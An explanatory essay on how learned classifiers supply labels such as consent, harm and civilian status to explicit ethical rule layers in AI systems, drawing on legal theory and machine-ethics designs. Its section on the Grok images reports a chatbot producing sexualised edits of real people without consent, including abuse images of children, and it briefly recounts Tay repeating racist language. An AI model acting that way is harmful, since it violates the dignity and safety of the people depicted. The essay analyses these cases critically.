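# Learned case classification beneath explicit ethical rules in AI systems

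## Rules, cases and the step that joins them

Machine ethics is the branch of AI research that tries to build machines that treat people in morally acceptable ways. Some of its designs contain written ethical rules, such as "do not touch a patient without consent", which a person can read and a program can apply. Before the program can apply that rule, something must determine whether the patient consents at that moment. In some designs, a model trained on data does this by deciding whether the situation falls under a word in the rule, such as "consent". This step is learned case classification.

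Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, found 49 papers describing 48 machines with some ethical theory built into them. Researchers often sort such machines using a division that Colin Allen and colleagues proposed in 2005. Top-down designs start from an ethical theory and work out what it implies for a case. Bottom-up designs learn from examples of human judgement or behaviour. Hybrids do some of each. In the hybrid systems that raise the question of case classification, a rule layer derives a verdict by applying explicit, human-readable rules to the output of one or more learned components. The behaviour of these components comes from training on data, not from hand-written instructions.

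### A patient who stiffens

Suppose a care robot helps nursing home residents wash, and its designers have given it a rule not to keep touching a patient who does not consent. It takes hold of a woman's forearm to guide her hand to the basin. She stiffens and says nothing, and the robot can either continue or let go.

As a syllogism, an argument in which two premises yield a conclusion, the decision to let go looks like this:

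- Rule: if a patient does not consent to the robot's touch, the robot must stop touching her.
- Classification: this patient, who has stiffened and said nothing, does not consent.
- Verdict: the robot must stop touching this patient.

Legal theorists call this pattern the legal syllogism. Duarte d'Almeida (2019), in *On the Legal Syllogism*, states it as follows: for every x, if x is F, then x ought to be G; a is F; therefore a ought to be G. Here a is the woman at the basin, F is "does not consent to the touch" and G is "released". He argues against the pattern as an account of what courts do. If a statute makes it an offence to carry a ballot paper out of a polling station, it follows from the statute and the facts that the accused shall be guilty of an offence. It does not follow, he argues, that the court ought to find the accused guilty, because finding someone guilty is an act of the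 court, and the statute's rule contains nothing about that act. This objection does not apply to the care robot's rule, which is addressed to the robot and forbids an act of the robot's own.

The same decision fits in a short formula:

D = R(C(x))

Here x is the information the system has about the situation from its sensors and records. In this case, the arm has gone rigid, the microphone has picked up no speech, and she agreed to a wash yesterday. C is the function that classifies x and records the result as a label, either "consent: yes" or "consent: no". R is the rule layer, a function that turns labels into verdicts. For a single rule, R is a two-row table in which "consent: no" gives "stop" and "consent: yes" gives "may continue". D is the resulting decision.

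Because C is nested inside R, R receives only the label C(x), never x itself. If two patients both come out as "consent: no", so that C(x₁) = C(x₂), R returns the same verdict for both, however else they differ. With a table this small the converse also holds, since different labels always give different verdicts. Anyone who accepts the rule but disputes the verdict is therefore disputing x or C, which is the basis of the objection that citing the rule explains little.

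### Four questions about one rigid arm

Case classification means deciding whether a situation falls under a term used in a rule. People easily confuse it with three related tasks, and the example of the woman at the basin helps to distinguish them.

Detection establishes the plain facts. Did she stiffen at all? Perhaps a thick sleeve threw off the pressure sensor, or she has a tremor. A second camera or a nurse at the door could answer this without having any view about consent. (Some systems run one network straight from video to label. Detection then happens inside C, and no record shows which facts went into the label.)

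Interpretation settles what a term in the rule means, in advance of any one case. With no patient present, an ethics board might decide that consent means some sign of willingness and not just a lack of protest, or that agreement given one day expires overnight.

Two nurses can agree on the facts and on what consent means, and still disagree about whether a patient has withdrawn it. Both accept that she held out her arm ten seconds ago, went rigid at the touch and has not spoken. Both also accept that consent needs a sign of willingness and that a patient can withdraw it. One nurse has seen plenty of patients brace like that and carry on contentedly. The other thinks a rigid arm is as clear a refusal as a frail patient is likely to give. Their disagreement is about classification, and neither the video nor the board's definition settles it.

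Weighing determines which rule or consideration prevails when several apply. Suppose the robot is holding the woman upright between bed and chair when she stiffens, and it also has the rule "do not let a patient fall". The label "consent: no" now requires letting go, and the label "would fall: yes" requires holding on. In the formula, R takes more than one label, D = R(C₁(x), C₂(x)), and the weighing is whatever ranking the designers have put inside R. Reversing that ranking would change what the robot does but not either label. Similarly, a better pressure sensor would correct a detection error but would not resolve the case of the two nurses.

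### How lawyers divide the same ground

Courts have faced this problem much longer than engineers have, and the Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick drew the division that best fits the robot. In *Legal Reasoning and Legal Theory* (1978), he summarized the judge's work in his own formula, R + F = C, or rule plus facts yields conclusion. Most of the difficulty lies in F. Sopiński (2019), in *Neil McCormick's Theory of Legal Reasoning and Its Evolution*, reports that MacCormick thought this formula "the essential truth" but still held that deduction settles only the clear cases.

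Part of the difficulty of applying a rule to a case is proving the facts. Rules of evidence determine which factual claims a court will treat as true, and MacCormick discussed them alongside deduction. *Book Review* (Kloepfer, 1980) reports three names for the problems that remain after proof: the problems of interpretation, relevancy and classification.

MacCormick's problem of interpretation arises when the rule "if p, then q" is ambiguous and the judge must choose between "if p′, then q" and "if p″, then q". For the robot, p′ might be "the patient has given no sign of willingness" and p″ "the patient has given some sign of refusal". A silent, limp patient satisfies p′ but not p″. The problem of classification arises when the court has certain primary facts, which Sopiński writes as r, but does not know whether they amount to the secondary facts p that the rule mentions. In the robot's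 case, r is the patient's rigid arm and silence, and p is the patient's not consenting.

Proof thus corresponds to detection, while interpretation and classification keep their names. Relevancy, which concerns whether any rule attaches a consequence to the facts, fits less neatly. Suppose the robot lets go of the woman's arm, then stands over her and films her. She objects, but no rule in its rule layer concerns filming. A judge in the equivalent position can ask whether the law should recognise such a rule and give reasons for doing so. The rule layer cannot do this. If no rule fires, the robot carries on, so its designers settled the question when they chose which rules to write. Part of weighing also belongs under relevancy, since MacCormick's practical illustration of the problem, as Sopiński describes it, is a case in which two competing rules might apply.

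The border between interpretation and classification is less clear than the example of the nurses suggests. MacCormick, as quoted by Kloepfer, held that solving any of the three problems involves "making a choice between two rival norms", because formal justice requires treating like cases alike. Spaak's *Deduction, Legal Reasoning, and the Rule of Law* quotes his view that a judge must decide today's case on grounds that the judge would accept for similar cases later. So a judge who holds that this woman's stiffening was a refusal has also ruled, within limits, on stiffening in general, and the classification in her case becomes an interpretation of the rule for the next patient. A learned component makes no such ruling. It labels this patient, and any regularity it follows across patients is implicit in its trained parameters.

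A judge must also give reasons for the choice, and MacCormick denied that those reasons could be a further deduction. He called them second-order justification. The judge asks what would follow if the ruling held generally, whether it contradicts any existing rule, and whether it fits the principles behind the law as a whole. A nurse could argue for the label "consent: no" in the same way, by pointing out that if going rigid never counts as refusal, patients who cannot speak have hardly any way to refuse.

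H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher on whose work MacCormick built, wrote in 1958 that "logic is silent on how to classify particulars". Three years earlier he had described how an apparently factual question, such as whether a man signed a document, can turn into a hybrid one, in which the court must decide whether what he did is "to count as signing a document" for the purpose of the rule. Duarte d'Almeida quotes that passage to show that defenders of the legal syllogism know about the difficulty. They answer it with the Polish legal theorist Jerzy Wróblewski's distinction between internal justification, which concerns whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and external justification, which concerns whether the premises are true. The syllogism covers only the first. Similarly, a correctly programmed rule layer provides internal justification every time it runs, but the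 label it receives still needs external justification.

The German legal theorist Robert Alexy proposed writing the missing part down. Between the rule and the bare description of the facts, the judge inserts as many general premises as the case needs. For the woman at the basin the chain might run:

1. If a patient does not consent to the touch, the robot must stop.
2. If a patient resists the touch with her body, she does not consent to it.
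3. If a patient goes rigid when touched, she resists the touch with her body.
4. This patient went rigid when touched.
5. Therefore the robot must stop.

Premises 2 and 3 are general statements that connect the robot's rule to the facts of the case. They are not in its rulebook, and they do not describe anything that happened. Because they are written out, a critic can challenge each one separately. The nurse who has watched patients brace and carry on, for example, would dispute premise 3. A hybrid system holds premise 1 in its rule layer and gets premise 4 from its sensors, but it uses a trained function in place of premises 2 and 3.

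### Designs that split the work

Engineers in machine ethics arrived at the same division of labour. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) found that most of the main implemented systems had something like two stages: one turns information about the world into logical or numerical statements, and the other reasons over those statements. The system usually credited as the first is an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, built by Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech. It gathers evidence about a proposed strike in logical form, checks the strike against prohibitions and obligations, and vetoes it if it violates any of them. A later version from the same laboratory monitors conversations between caregivers and patients with Parkinson's disease, whose faces often no longer show what they feel. One part records cues such as raised voices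 as logical facts, and a set of rules then selects an intervention, such as a remark or a gesture.

Dennis and Fisher recommend an architecture that explicitly separates ethical reasoning from the gathering of evidence. A single ethical arbiter does the explicit reasoning, using input from several evidential reasoners, each responsible for one ethical feature such as safety or privacy. One benefit is that engineers could verify the arbiter separately from checking the accuracy of the evidence. Dennis and Fisher also noticed that little work had gone into producing the evidence. The case studies they surveyed either used very simple mechanisms or had an oracle supply the facts. Arkin's group stated that its research assumed accurate target discrimination, and its test scenarios supplied the relevant information at the start.

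Two later proposals are more explicit about giving the evidence stage to machine learning. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) argue that a system that learns morals from behaviour learns what people do, including the racist things they do, and that how people ought to behave does not follow from this. Their example is Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist and misogynistic language from Twitter users and repeated it. Learning from professional ethicists instead would not help much, they add, because experiments have found that ethicists' judgements about cases are open to bias too. They conclude that the principles have to come from ethical theory. They choose deontology, the ethics of duty that goes back to Kant, and keep machine learning for a narrower job.

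Their system assesses action plans of the form "if such-and-such reasons apply, do A". Applying an ethical principle to a plan yields a test proposition, which must be true for the plan to be ethical. For example, an ambulance driver might plan to switch on the siren whenever that gets the ambulance to its destination sooner. The generalisation principle requires that an agent's reasons would still hold if everyone acted on them, so the test proposition is that sirens would still speed ambulances up if all ambulances used them on every trip, emergency or not. The proposition comes from ethics, but whether it is true is an empirical question. If observation showed that most drivers would come to ignore sirens, the proposition would be false and the plan unethical.

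Their driving example uses a different principle, respect for autonomy. An agent must not adopt a plan that the agent is rationally bound to regard as inconsistent with someone else's ethical plan, unless that person has given informed consent. Write A for an action and G for the reasons behind it. Agent a's plan is then consistent with agent b's when

◇P(Aₐ ∧ A_b) ∨ ¬□P(Gₐ ∧ G_b)

P means "it is physically possible that", ◇ means "a can rationally believe that" and □ means "rationality requires a to believe that". In words, either a can rationally believe that both actions could happen together, or a can rationally believe that the two sets of reasons could never apply at once.

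A pedestrian dashes in front of a fast-moving car. The driver can slam on the brake and miss him, but another car is following closely, and a sudden stop could cause a crash. The candidate plans are to brake and not to brake, and both rest on the same reasons. Kim and colleagues test braking against the plans that an injury would prevent the driver behind from carrying out. The driver in front can rationally believe that braking and those plans are jointly possible, because the car behind may stop in time. This may be improbable, but the test requires only possibility, so the first half of the formula is true and braking passes.

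The pedestrian likewise has many plans that death or serious injury would end. The driver cannot rationally believe that not braking is compatible with those plans, so the first half is false. The driver also has no ground for thinking that the two sets of reasons exclude each other, so the second half is false too. Not braking therefore violates the pedestrian's autonomy, and the driver should brake. The remaining principles need no check, because only the plan to brake is left.

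Kim and colleagues judge the truth of these propositions by inspection in their paper, but a working vehicle would use machine learning and other empirical methods. Those methods would also have to establish the conditions in the plan, that a car is close behind and that the thing ahead is a pedestrian. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona kept changing its classification of what was ahead in the seconds before its fatal crash. In terms of D = R(C(x)), the learned component C returns "true" or "false" for each proposition, and the rule layer R uses those values to produce the decision D.

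Whether a physical act violates someone's autonomy can depend on what that person is planning. Kim and colleagues describe a man who starts across a road to catch a bus, fails to notice a car, and is dragged back by a bystander. The bystander coerces him but leaves his autonomy intact. He planned to cross if no cars were coming, and the bystander stopped him because one was, so their reasons cannot both apply. Similarly, the care robot's plan to go on washing is acceptable if it is consistent with what the woman intends or if she has given informed consent, and her rigid arm is part of the evidence about both.

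Kim and colleagues argue that learning does "none of the normative work" in this arrangement and serves only to evaluate propositions that the principles have already generated. In their view, this holds even when the facts concern people's values. For example, whether drivers accept that others will pull out into moving traffic without waiting for a gap varies by country. A system may learn which attitude prevails, and the answer may change which plan maximises utility, but the attitude enters the calculation as a fact about the world. Kim and colleagues conclude that the part of an AI system that makes ethically relevant decisions must be rule-based.

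Song and Yeung (2022), in *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs*, want a similar split for other reasons. Philosophers disagree about moral theory, so it is hard to choose a theory to program, and learned systems are opaque. Song and Yeung object to an earlier hybrid by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, which codes several moral duties explicitly and uses machine learning to rank them. Because the ranking is learned, nobody knows which parameters produce it, and it may reflect the prejudices of the people who supplied the training data.

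Their alternative moves learning to an earlier point. A learned component uses sensor data and what people tell the machine to compute the values of the morally relevant variables, such as how likely and how good or bad each outcome is. Explicit algorithms then apply moral rules to those values. The rule layer contains several rules from rival theories, all with equal status. Under a principle of selection, the system activates a rule in a given context if and only if all the information the rule needs is available or easy to obtain and calculate.

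Utility maximisation requires a probability and a numerical value for every outcome, while maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, requires only a ranking of the worst outcomes. Suppose, using invented figures, that washing a willing patient is worth 4, washing an unwilling one −10, and letting go 0. If the learned component puts the chance that the woman is unwilling at 0.3, utility maximisation gives 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−10) = −0.2 for washing, so the robot lets go. At a chance of 0.25 it gives 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × (−10) = 0.5, so the robot carries on. Under maximin the robot lets go in both cases, because the worst outcome of washing, −10, is below 0. If the learned component cannot produce a usable probability, the principle of selection excludes utility maximisation and maximin applies, so in this design the available information affects both the choice of rule and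 the rule's inputs.

Several rules can be active at once, and Song and Yeung expect them to agree more often than one might fear. Their example is the footbridge case, where pushing one man off a bridge would stop a trolley that is about to kill five people. A rule against doing harm forbids the push, and so does maximin, because the worst result of pushing is that the trolley fails to stop and all six die. They admit that the design could go wrong, for example if an autonomous weapon activated utility maximisation and sacrificed a small group of civilians to save a larger group of soldiers. They argue that a system with a single theory runs the same risk, and they speculate that the case would be rare because the quantities needed for utility maximisation are so hard to compute in war.

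Song and Yeung accept an opaque learned component because it is effective, and they add that supervised training can make its results more predictable. They argue that "the normative elements in a moral decision-making are explainable" because the explicit algorithms in the rule layer show which principle the system activated and what value each parameter had. In the case of the woman at the basin, a reviewer could establish afterwards that the robot applied utility maximisation with a 0.25 chance that she was unwilling, but not how the learned component arrived at 0.25.

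## Harm, consent and civilian status as things to be classified

A learned component's estimate of a 0.25 chance that the woman at the basin is unwilling depends on some account of what unwillingness is. Philosophers and lawyers have several rival accounts of consent, and also of harm and civilian status, which designers put into ethical rules for machines too. The accounts agree about most situations, but where they disagree, the same situation can get opposite labels.

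### Harm

The most widely held definition of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. As Hanna states it in *Harm* (2015), an event is overall harmful for someone if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur than she is as a result of it.

Suppose the robot grips the woman's forearm too hard and bruises it. Without the grip she would have no bruise, so the grip harmed her. Now suppose she was slipping at the time and would have broken her hip if the robot had not held on. A camera pointed at her arm would record the same grip and bruise in both cases, but this time she would have been worse off without the grip, so on this account it did not harm her overall.

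The philosopher Elizabeth Harman defines harm without the comparison. On her view, causing someone pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death is enough to harm them, so the robot harmed the woman both times, though it may have been right to do so the second time. Sensors can detect harm in this sense much more easily. But Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, object that the definition misses harms that leave the victim comfortable. If a thief takes half of someone's lottery winnings, the victim keeps the other half and is not in an intrinsically bad state.

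The counterfactual account has two well-known problems. One is pre-emption, in which a cause produces a bad outcome that something else would have produced anyway. In an example by the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball that would have killed him hits his body. He is no worse off for having had the heart attack, so the account implies that it did not harm him.

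The other problem for the counterfactual comparative account is failure to benefit. Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin is worse off than he would otherwise have been, so the account implies that Batman has harmed him, when he has not. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) counts this as one of the most serious challenges the account faces. If a care robot's rule "do not harm a patient" relied on this account, the robot would break the rule every time it could have made a patient more comfortable with a second blanket and didn't.

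Richens and colleagues, who work in machine learning, turn the counterfactual account into something a program can calculate. They measure harm against a default action, which the analyst must choose. For outcomes that one can list, the harm done by action a in context x with outcome y is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Yₐ̄ = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here ā is the default action, y* ranges over the outcomes that might have followed from it, and U is the utility of the person affected. Because of the "max", only outcomes in which she would have done better add to the harm. If the default is that Batman keeps his clubs, keeping them does no harm, because the action and the default are the same. If he were a shop clerk and Robin had already paid for the clubs, the default would be to hand them over, and keeping them would do harm. To handle pre-emption, Richens and colleagues calculate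 harm along only some of the causal paths. When Alice robs Bob a moment before Eve would have done so, they block the path that runs through Eve's behaviour, so Alice's robbery counts as harm.

Richens and colleagues also show why records of outcomes are not enough to identify harm. In their example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover unaided, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are identical, but treatment 1 kills no one, while in their model 10% of all patients die from treatment 2 when they would have recovered without it.

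A clinical trial cannot reveal that difference, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) explains, in its case against the counterfactual definition, that trial data can only put bounds on this kind of harm. In the example, half of the untreated patients survive and 20% of the treated patients die. The treatment could have killed none of the patients, if everyone who died would have died anyway, or as many as 20%, if all of them would have lived without it. These bounds are the same for both treatments, so the label "harmful" depends on a causal model that the trial does not provide.

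Researchers measure harm against different baselines. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns systems that learn which actions to take, defines a person as harmed when the action that does better on average leaves her worse off than the alternative would have. The baseline is therefore whichever less effective action the analyst picks.

### A soldier in a river

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility in place of a default action. On their definition, an event harms someone if two conditions hold:

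- The utility of the actual outcome is below the default utility.
- The event, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

They also use a more permissive test of causation. To test whether an event caused an outcome, the analyst imagines the event going differently and checks whether the outcome changes, but may hold other features of the situation as they actually were. In Batman's case, the cannonball did not kill him, because he was already dead. If the analyst holds that fact fixed and removes the heart attack, Batman lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and it harmed him if the default is that he is alive.

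Richens and colleagues responded with a case in which the two definitions disagree about whether an officer's decision harmed a soldier. The soldier is drowning in a river while the officer, who has a responsibility to help if he can, stands on the bank. Two enemy sharpshooters are watching. Sharpshooter 1 will fire if the officer attempts a rescue, and sharpshooter 2 will fire if he does not. The officer stays where he is, and sharpshooter 2 shoots the soldier dead.

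Richens and colleagues compare the officer's inaction with a rescue attempt. If he had swum out, sharpshooter 1 would have killed the soldier. The soldier's utility is 0 in both cases, so the harm is max{0, 0 − 0} = 0. Choosing inaction as the default also gives 0, because the officer's inaction would then be compared with itself, so the label is "harm: no" under either default.

Beckers and colleagues' definition classifies the officer's inaction as harm. The first condition holds because the default utility must be above 0, since otherwise not even sharpshooter 2 would have harmed the soldier. For the second, the analyst may hold fixed the fact that sharpshooter 1 did not fire. With that fixed, if the officer had attempted a rescue, sharpshooter 2 would not have fired either and the soldier would have survived, so the officer's inaction counts as a cause of the soldier's death. Beckers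 and colleagues also define a stricter kind of harm, which excludes cases where the alternative would really have turned out worse. The officer's inaction is not excluded, because the soldier would really have died even if the officer had attempted a rescue.

Most people will probably agree with Richens and colleagues here, since nothing the officer did could have saved the man. But the odd label comes from holding a fact fixed while changing the action, which also produced the sensible label for Batman's heart attack. Richens and colleagues get the sensible answer in both cases because they decide case by case which causal paths to count. Beckers and colleagues object that this freedom lets a modeller tailor the result.

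Richens and colleagues accept that the causal facts alone cannot settle whether someone was harmed. They describe two stories with identical causal structure. In one, a thief steals $1 from Bob and thereby prevents a better thief from stealing $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob dead to spare him from being tortured to death. Intuitively, the thief harmed Bob and Alice did not. They conclude that "did Alice harm Bob?" has no single answer until someone specifies which kind of harm is meant.

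Beckers and colleagues find the same gap in their own definition. They suggest that a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, because waiters there depend on tips and expect them, but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip. The causal structure is the same as in the golf clubs example, and the utilities can be too. Only the default differs, and they offer no general method for choosing it.

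The classification also depends on which options the model includes. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a stationary car ahead, 8 seconds away. Its standard gives the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, so it steers into the safety fence without alerting him, and he is mildly injured. If the only options were the fence and a much worse crash, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob says he could have swerved clear if the car had warned him. If the model also includes alerting him, and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him.

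Sensors can detect much of what these definitions require, such as a bruise, a fence and perhaps pain. Text can help establish the default, because a clinical guideline or a receipt for golf clubs is evidence of what someone was entitled to expect. Neither sensors nor text can show what would have happened instead, which has to come from a causal model. The choice of baseline has to come from a person or from whatever pattern a learned component picked up in training.

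### Consent

In medicine and research ethics, consent is valid only if the person has the capacity to decide, has adequate information and decides voluntarily. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, capacity means being able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. Any of the three conditions for consent can fail without a visible sign on video. The woman at the basin might nod pleasantly without understanding what the robot is about to do. Nobody may have told her that the wash includes her hair. Her daughter may have threatened to stop visiting if she makes any more trouble for the staff.

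Philosophers also disagree about what consent is, even when all three conditions hold. The legal philosophers Heidi Hurd and Larry Alexander treat it as a state of mind. On Alexander's version, a person consents when she inwardly waives her objection to what someone else will do, and anything she says is only evidence of this. Tom Dougherty argued in 2015 that consent is an act of communication. Consent changes what another person may do, much as a promise changes what the promiser must do, and on this view it has to be expressed openly between them. Others hold that consent requires both the state of mind and the communication.

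The disagreement shows up when the woman is happy to be washed but gives no sign of it, and when she wants the robot to stop but says "go on, then" because she hates being a nuisance.

| Account of consent | Willing, gives no sign | Unwilling, says "go on, then" |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Consents | Does not consent |
| Communication | Does not consent | Consents |
| Both | Does not consent | Does not consent |

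(The communication account might still find the second consent invalid if someone had pressured her into it. Not wanting to be a nuisance is hardly coercion, though.)

There are good reasons to treat consent as a state of mind and good reasons to treat it as communication. Touching someone against her will seems wrong because she does not want it, even if she politely says yes. But people have to be able to rely on one another's words, and a nurse who hears "go on, then" is not careless to go on. A designer who must choose a label can avoid some of the argument by requiring both willingness and communication, but some willing patients will then go unwashed. The choice also affects how useful a sensor is. If consent is communication, a microphone can record the consent itself, though not whether the patient understood what she was agreeing to. If consent is a state of mind, the recording is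 at best a clue.

### The Grok images

In late 2025 and early 2026, Grok, a chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI and available on his social network X, altered photographs of people without taking their consent into account. Users replied to other people's photographs and asked Grok to "put them in a bikini", and it posted the altered pictures. Some asked for the women to be covered in a doughnut-style glaze. PinkNews (2026) verified some of these images in *Ofcom makes ‘urgent contact’ with X over Grok generated child abuse material*.

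Computer Weekly reported a study by AI Forensics based on 50,000 tweets mentioning Grok from the week up to 1 January 2026. The study found that 53% contained people in "minimal attire", 81% of whom appeared to be women. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children, which then circulated on X.

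AI Forensics measured clothing and apparent sex, which are visible in an image, unlike consent. Suppose a swimwear model asks Grok to put her own portrait in a bikini, and a stranger makes the same request about the same portrait. Grok could return two identical files, one with her consent and one without. Any function that takes only the pixels as input gives both files the same label, so it must be wrong about one of them, however much training data is used. To label both correctly, a classifier also needs information from outside the image, such as a record that the woman agreed to this edit.

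Adding the text of the request helps only a little. It shows what the user wants and perhaps how the user feels about the person in the photograph. It may include the words "this is me", but a stranger can type those as easily as the person pictured can.

Musk said publicly that Grok would "refuse to produce anything illegal". However Grok works internally, following that rule means classifying requests as legal or illegal, and in many countries the legality of an intimate image depends on consent. In mid-January, X introduced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The block relies on two features a model can look for, a real person and revealing clothing, in place of consent, which the model cannot observe. It therefore wrongly blocks a woman from trying a swimsuit on her own picture, and it misses an edit that covers a fully dressed woman in glaze without her consent.

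X also applied the block unevenly. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted reports that the block covered Grok's public replies but not the Grok assistant on X, and that on the morning of 15 January people in the UK, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear. Five months later, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that Grok still hosted such material.

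Lawmakers have since written consent into the rules for these tools. An EU ban on nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (European Commission, 2026). As quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), it covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent for that generation or manipulation". Fines go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Requiring "unambiguous and explicit" consent settles part of the philosophical dispute for the purposes of the ban, because being willing without expressing it does not count.

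In England and Wales, by contrast, it is an offence to intentionally create an intimate image of someone without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consent, according to *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026). This rule and the EU wording can classify the same image differently. Suppose a photographer uses an AI system to generate a new nude image of a model who has posed nude for him for years and has told him to "do whatever you like with the pictures". A court might find that he reasonably believed she consented, and so committed no offence in England. Under the EU wording, however, consent is missing because she never explicitly agreed to that image. For images of children, consent plays no part, and the relevant classification is age.

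Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, reports that providers must build in adequate safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. Both work on requests and images, so they can greatly reduce the volume of abuse but still rely on proxies for consent. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. Platforms there have a duty to take proportionate measures against illegal content, including intimate image abuse. According to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom narrowed the case to these duties in October and had not yet reached findings on them.

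### Civilians

Harm and consent are everyday words that lawyers borrowed, while "civilian" has a treaty definition in the law of war. Article 50 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or to certain similar groups, such as organised resistance movements or inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an approaching invader. Anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

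Civilian status depends on membership, so appearance is a poor guide to it. A soldier on leave in jeans is not a civilian, while a munitions factory worker in overalls is a civilian even though the factory may be a lawful target.

Civilian status does not guarantee protection from attack. Article 51 protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", but the treaty does not define direct participation. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which acts as guardian of this body of law, called direct participation one of the most difficult unresolved issues in the field. It began a series of expert meetings in 2003 and published its *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* in 2009.

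Under the guidance, a specific act must meet three requirements. *Civilians participating in hostilities*, from Every Casualty, summarises the first two. The act must be likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy their property. It must also cause that harm directly, in one step, or form an integral part of a coordinated operation that does. The third requirement, belligerent nexus, is that the act must be designed to support one side of the conflict to the detriment of another. A villager who shoots a soldier to stop him from looting her house does not meet it. The guidance judges this by the act's objective purpose, so nobody has to know her intentions, but drone footage would still show someone firing at a soldier.

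Definitions of direct participation in hostilities differ on whether it includes assembling roadside bombs in a workshop. Under the ICRC guidance, planting and detonating the bomb is direct participation, but assembling it is not, because someone else has to take a further step before anyone gets hurt. A man who only assembles bombs therefore remains a civilian whom nobody may target. The American law-of-war scholar Michael Schmitt rejected that result in a critical analysis published in 2010, arguing that making such a bomb is close enough to the attack that opposing forces may strike the maker. The disagreement is about how to classify the man's work, not about what he did, and the classification determines whether opposing forces may kill him.

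Critics also object that the guidance counts members of organised armed groups as fighters only if they have a continuous combat function, meaning a lasting role that involves taking a direct part in hostilities. A national army's cook is therefore a lawful target at any time, while a rebel group's cook is not. A farmer who occasionally joins attacks also regains his protection each time he goes home, which critics call the revolving door. The ICRC accepts this as a consequence of the treaty's words "for such time".

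Schmitt took the drafting history as evidence of how contested the result was. About forty experts, including government lawyers and military officers, took part in the meetings. Many later asked the ICRC to remove their names so that they would not be seen as endorsing the guidance, and the ICRC published it without listing the participants. The guidance states that its examples only illustrate principles and are not absolute statements about how to classify particular conduct.

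Drone crews and targeting software cannot see membership or function, so they use proxies: a weapon, a uniform, apparent age and sex, a phone's contacts, or a pattern of movement. Each can mislead. For example, a rifle is weak evidence that someone is a fighter in places where farmers carry rifles. Van der Toorn's *‘Direct Participation in Hostilities’*, which tests the ICRC guidance against the war in Afghanistan, begins from the growing difficulty of telling peaceful civilians from irregular fighters. A proxy can also come to define the status it was meant to indicate. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration's method for counting drone casualties treated all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants, unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths.

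Harm and civilian status can also both be misclassified for the same strike. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone facing two neighbouring camps, one holding refugees and the other holding rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone reasons that bombing is the only way to help the refugees, but it misclassifies them and bombs their camp. Under the simple counterfactual account of harm, the strike did not harm the refugees, because the rebels would have killed them anyway.

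### Do these terms describe or evaluate?

A system with better access to the facts might still misapply these terms, because some of them seem to evaluate as well as describe. Bernard Williams, the English moral philosopher, popularised the idea of "thick concepts", such as "cruel" and "courageous", which do both at once. "Harm" looks like one of them. "Consent" is less obviously evaluative, but to say that someone validly consented is usually to say that the other person did not wrong her in a certain way.

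In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), John McDowell argued that the descriptive part of a concept like "cruel" cannot be separated from the evaluative part. If "cruel" were a descriptive classification plus a negative attitude, as his opponents held, an outsider with no grasp of why anyone cares about cruelty could learn the classification alone and apply it correctly to new cases. McDowell saw no reason to expect this, because the things insiders call cruel may have nothing else in common that can be described in neutral terms. Philosophers call such a concept shapeless at the descriptive level.

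McDowell could accept that any two acts that differ in cruelty also differ in some descriptive respect. That does not imply that all cruel acts share a descriptive feature. The definitions of harm give this view some support, because the cases of the tip and the golf clubs have the same causal structure and utility but differ in whether the person was entitled to expect something.

A learned component is a kind of outsider. It receives descriptions, such as pixels or words, along with labels from people who understand the concept, and it has to project from them to new cases. In 2000, Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to McDowell that people learn these words from a finite number of examples and then largely agree about new ones. They argued that this would be a miracle if the examples had nothing in common, so there must be some pattern, even if nobody can state it.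 A classifier that matches human labels on unfamiliar cases would count in favour of their view. That evidence is weaker when the unfamiliar cases come from the same source as the training examples, because a model can then succeed by picking up on features that merely tend to accompany the concept, such as bikinis in the case of non-consent.

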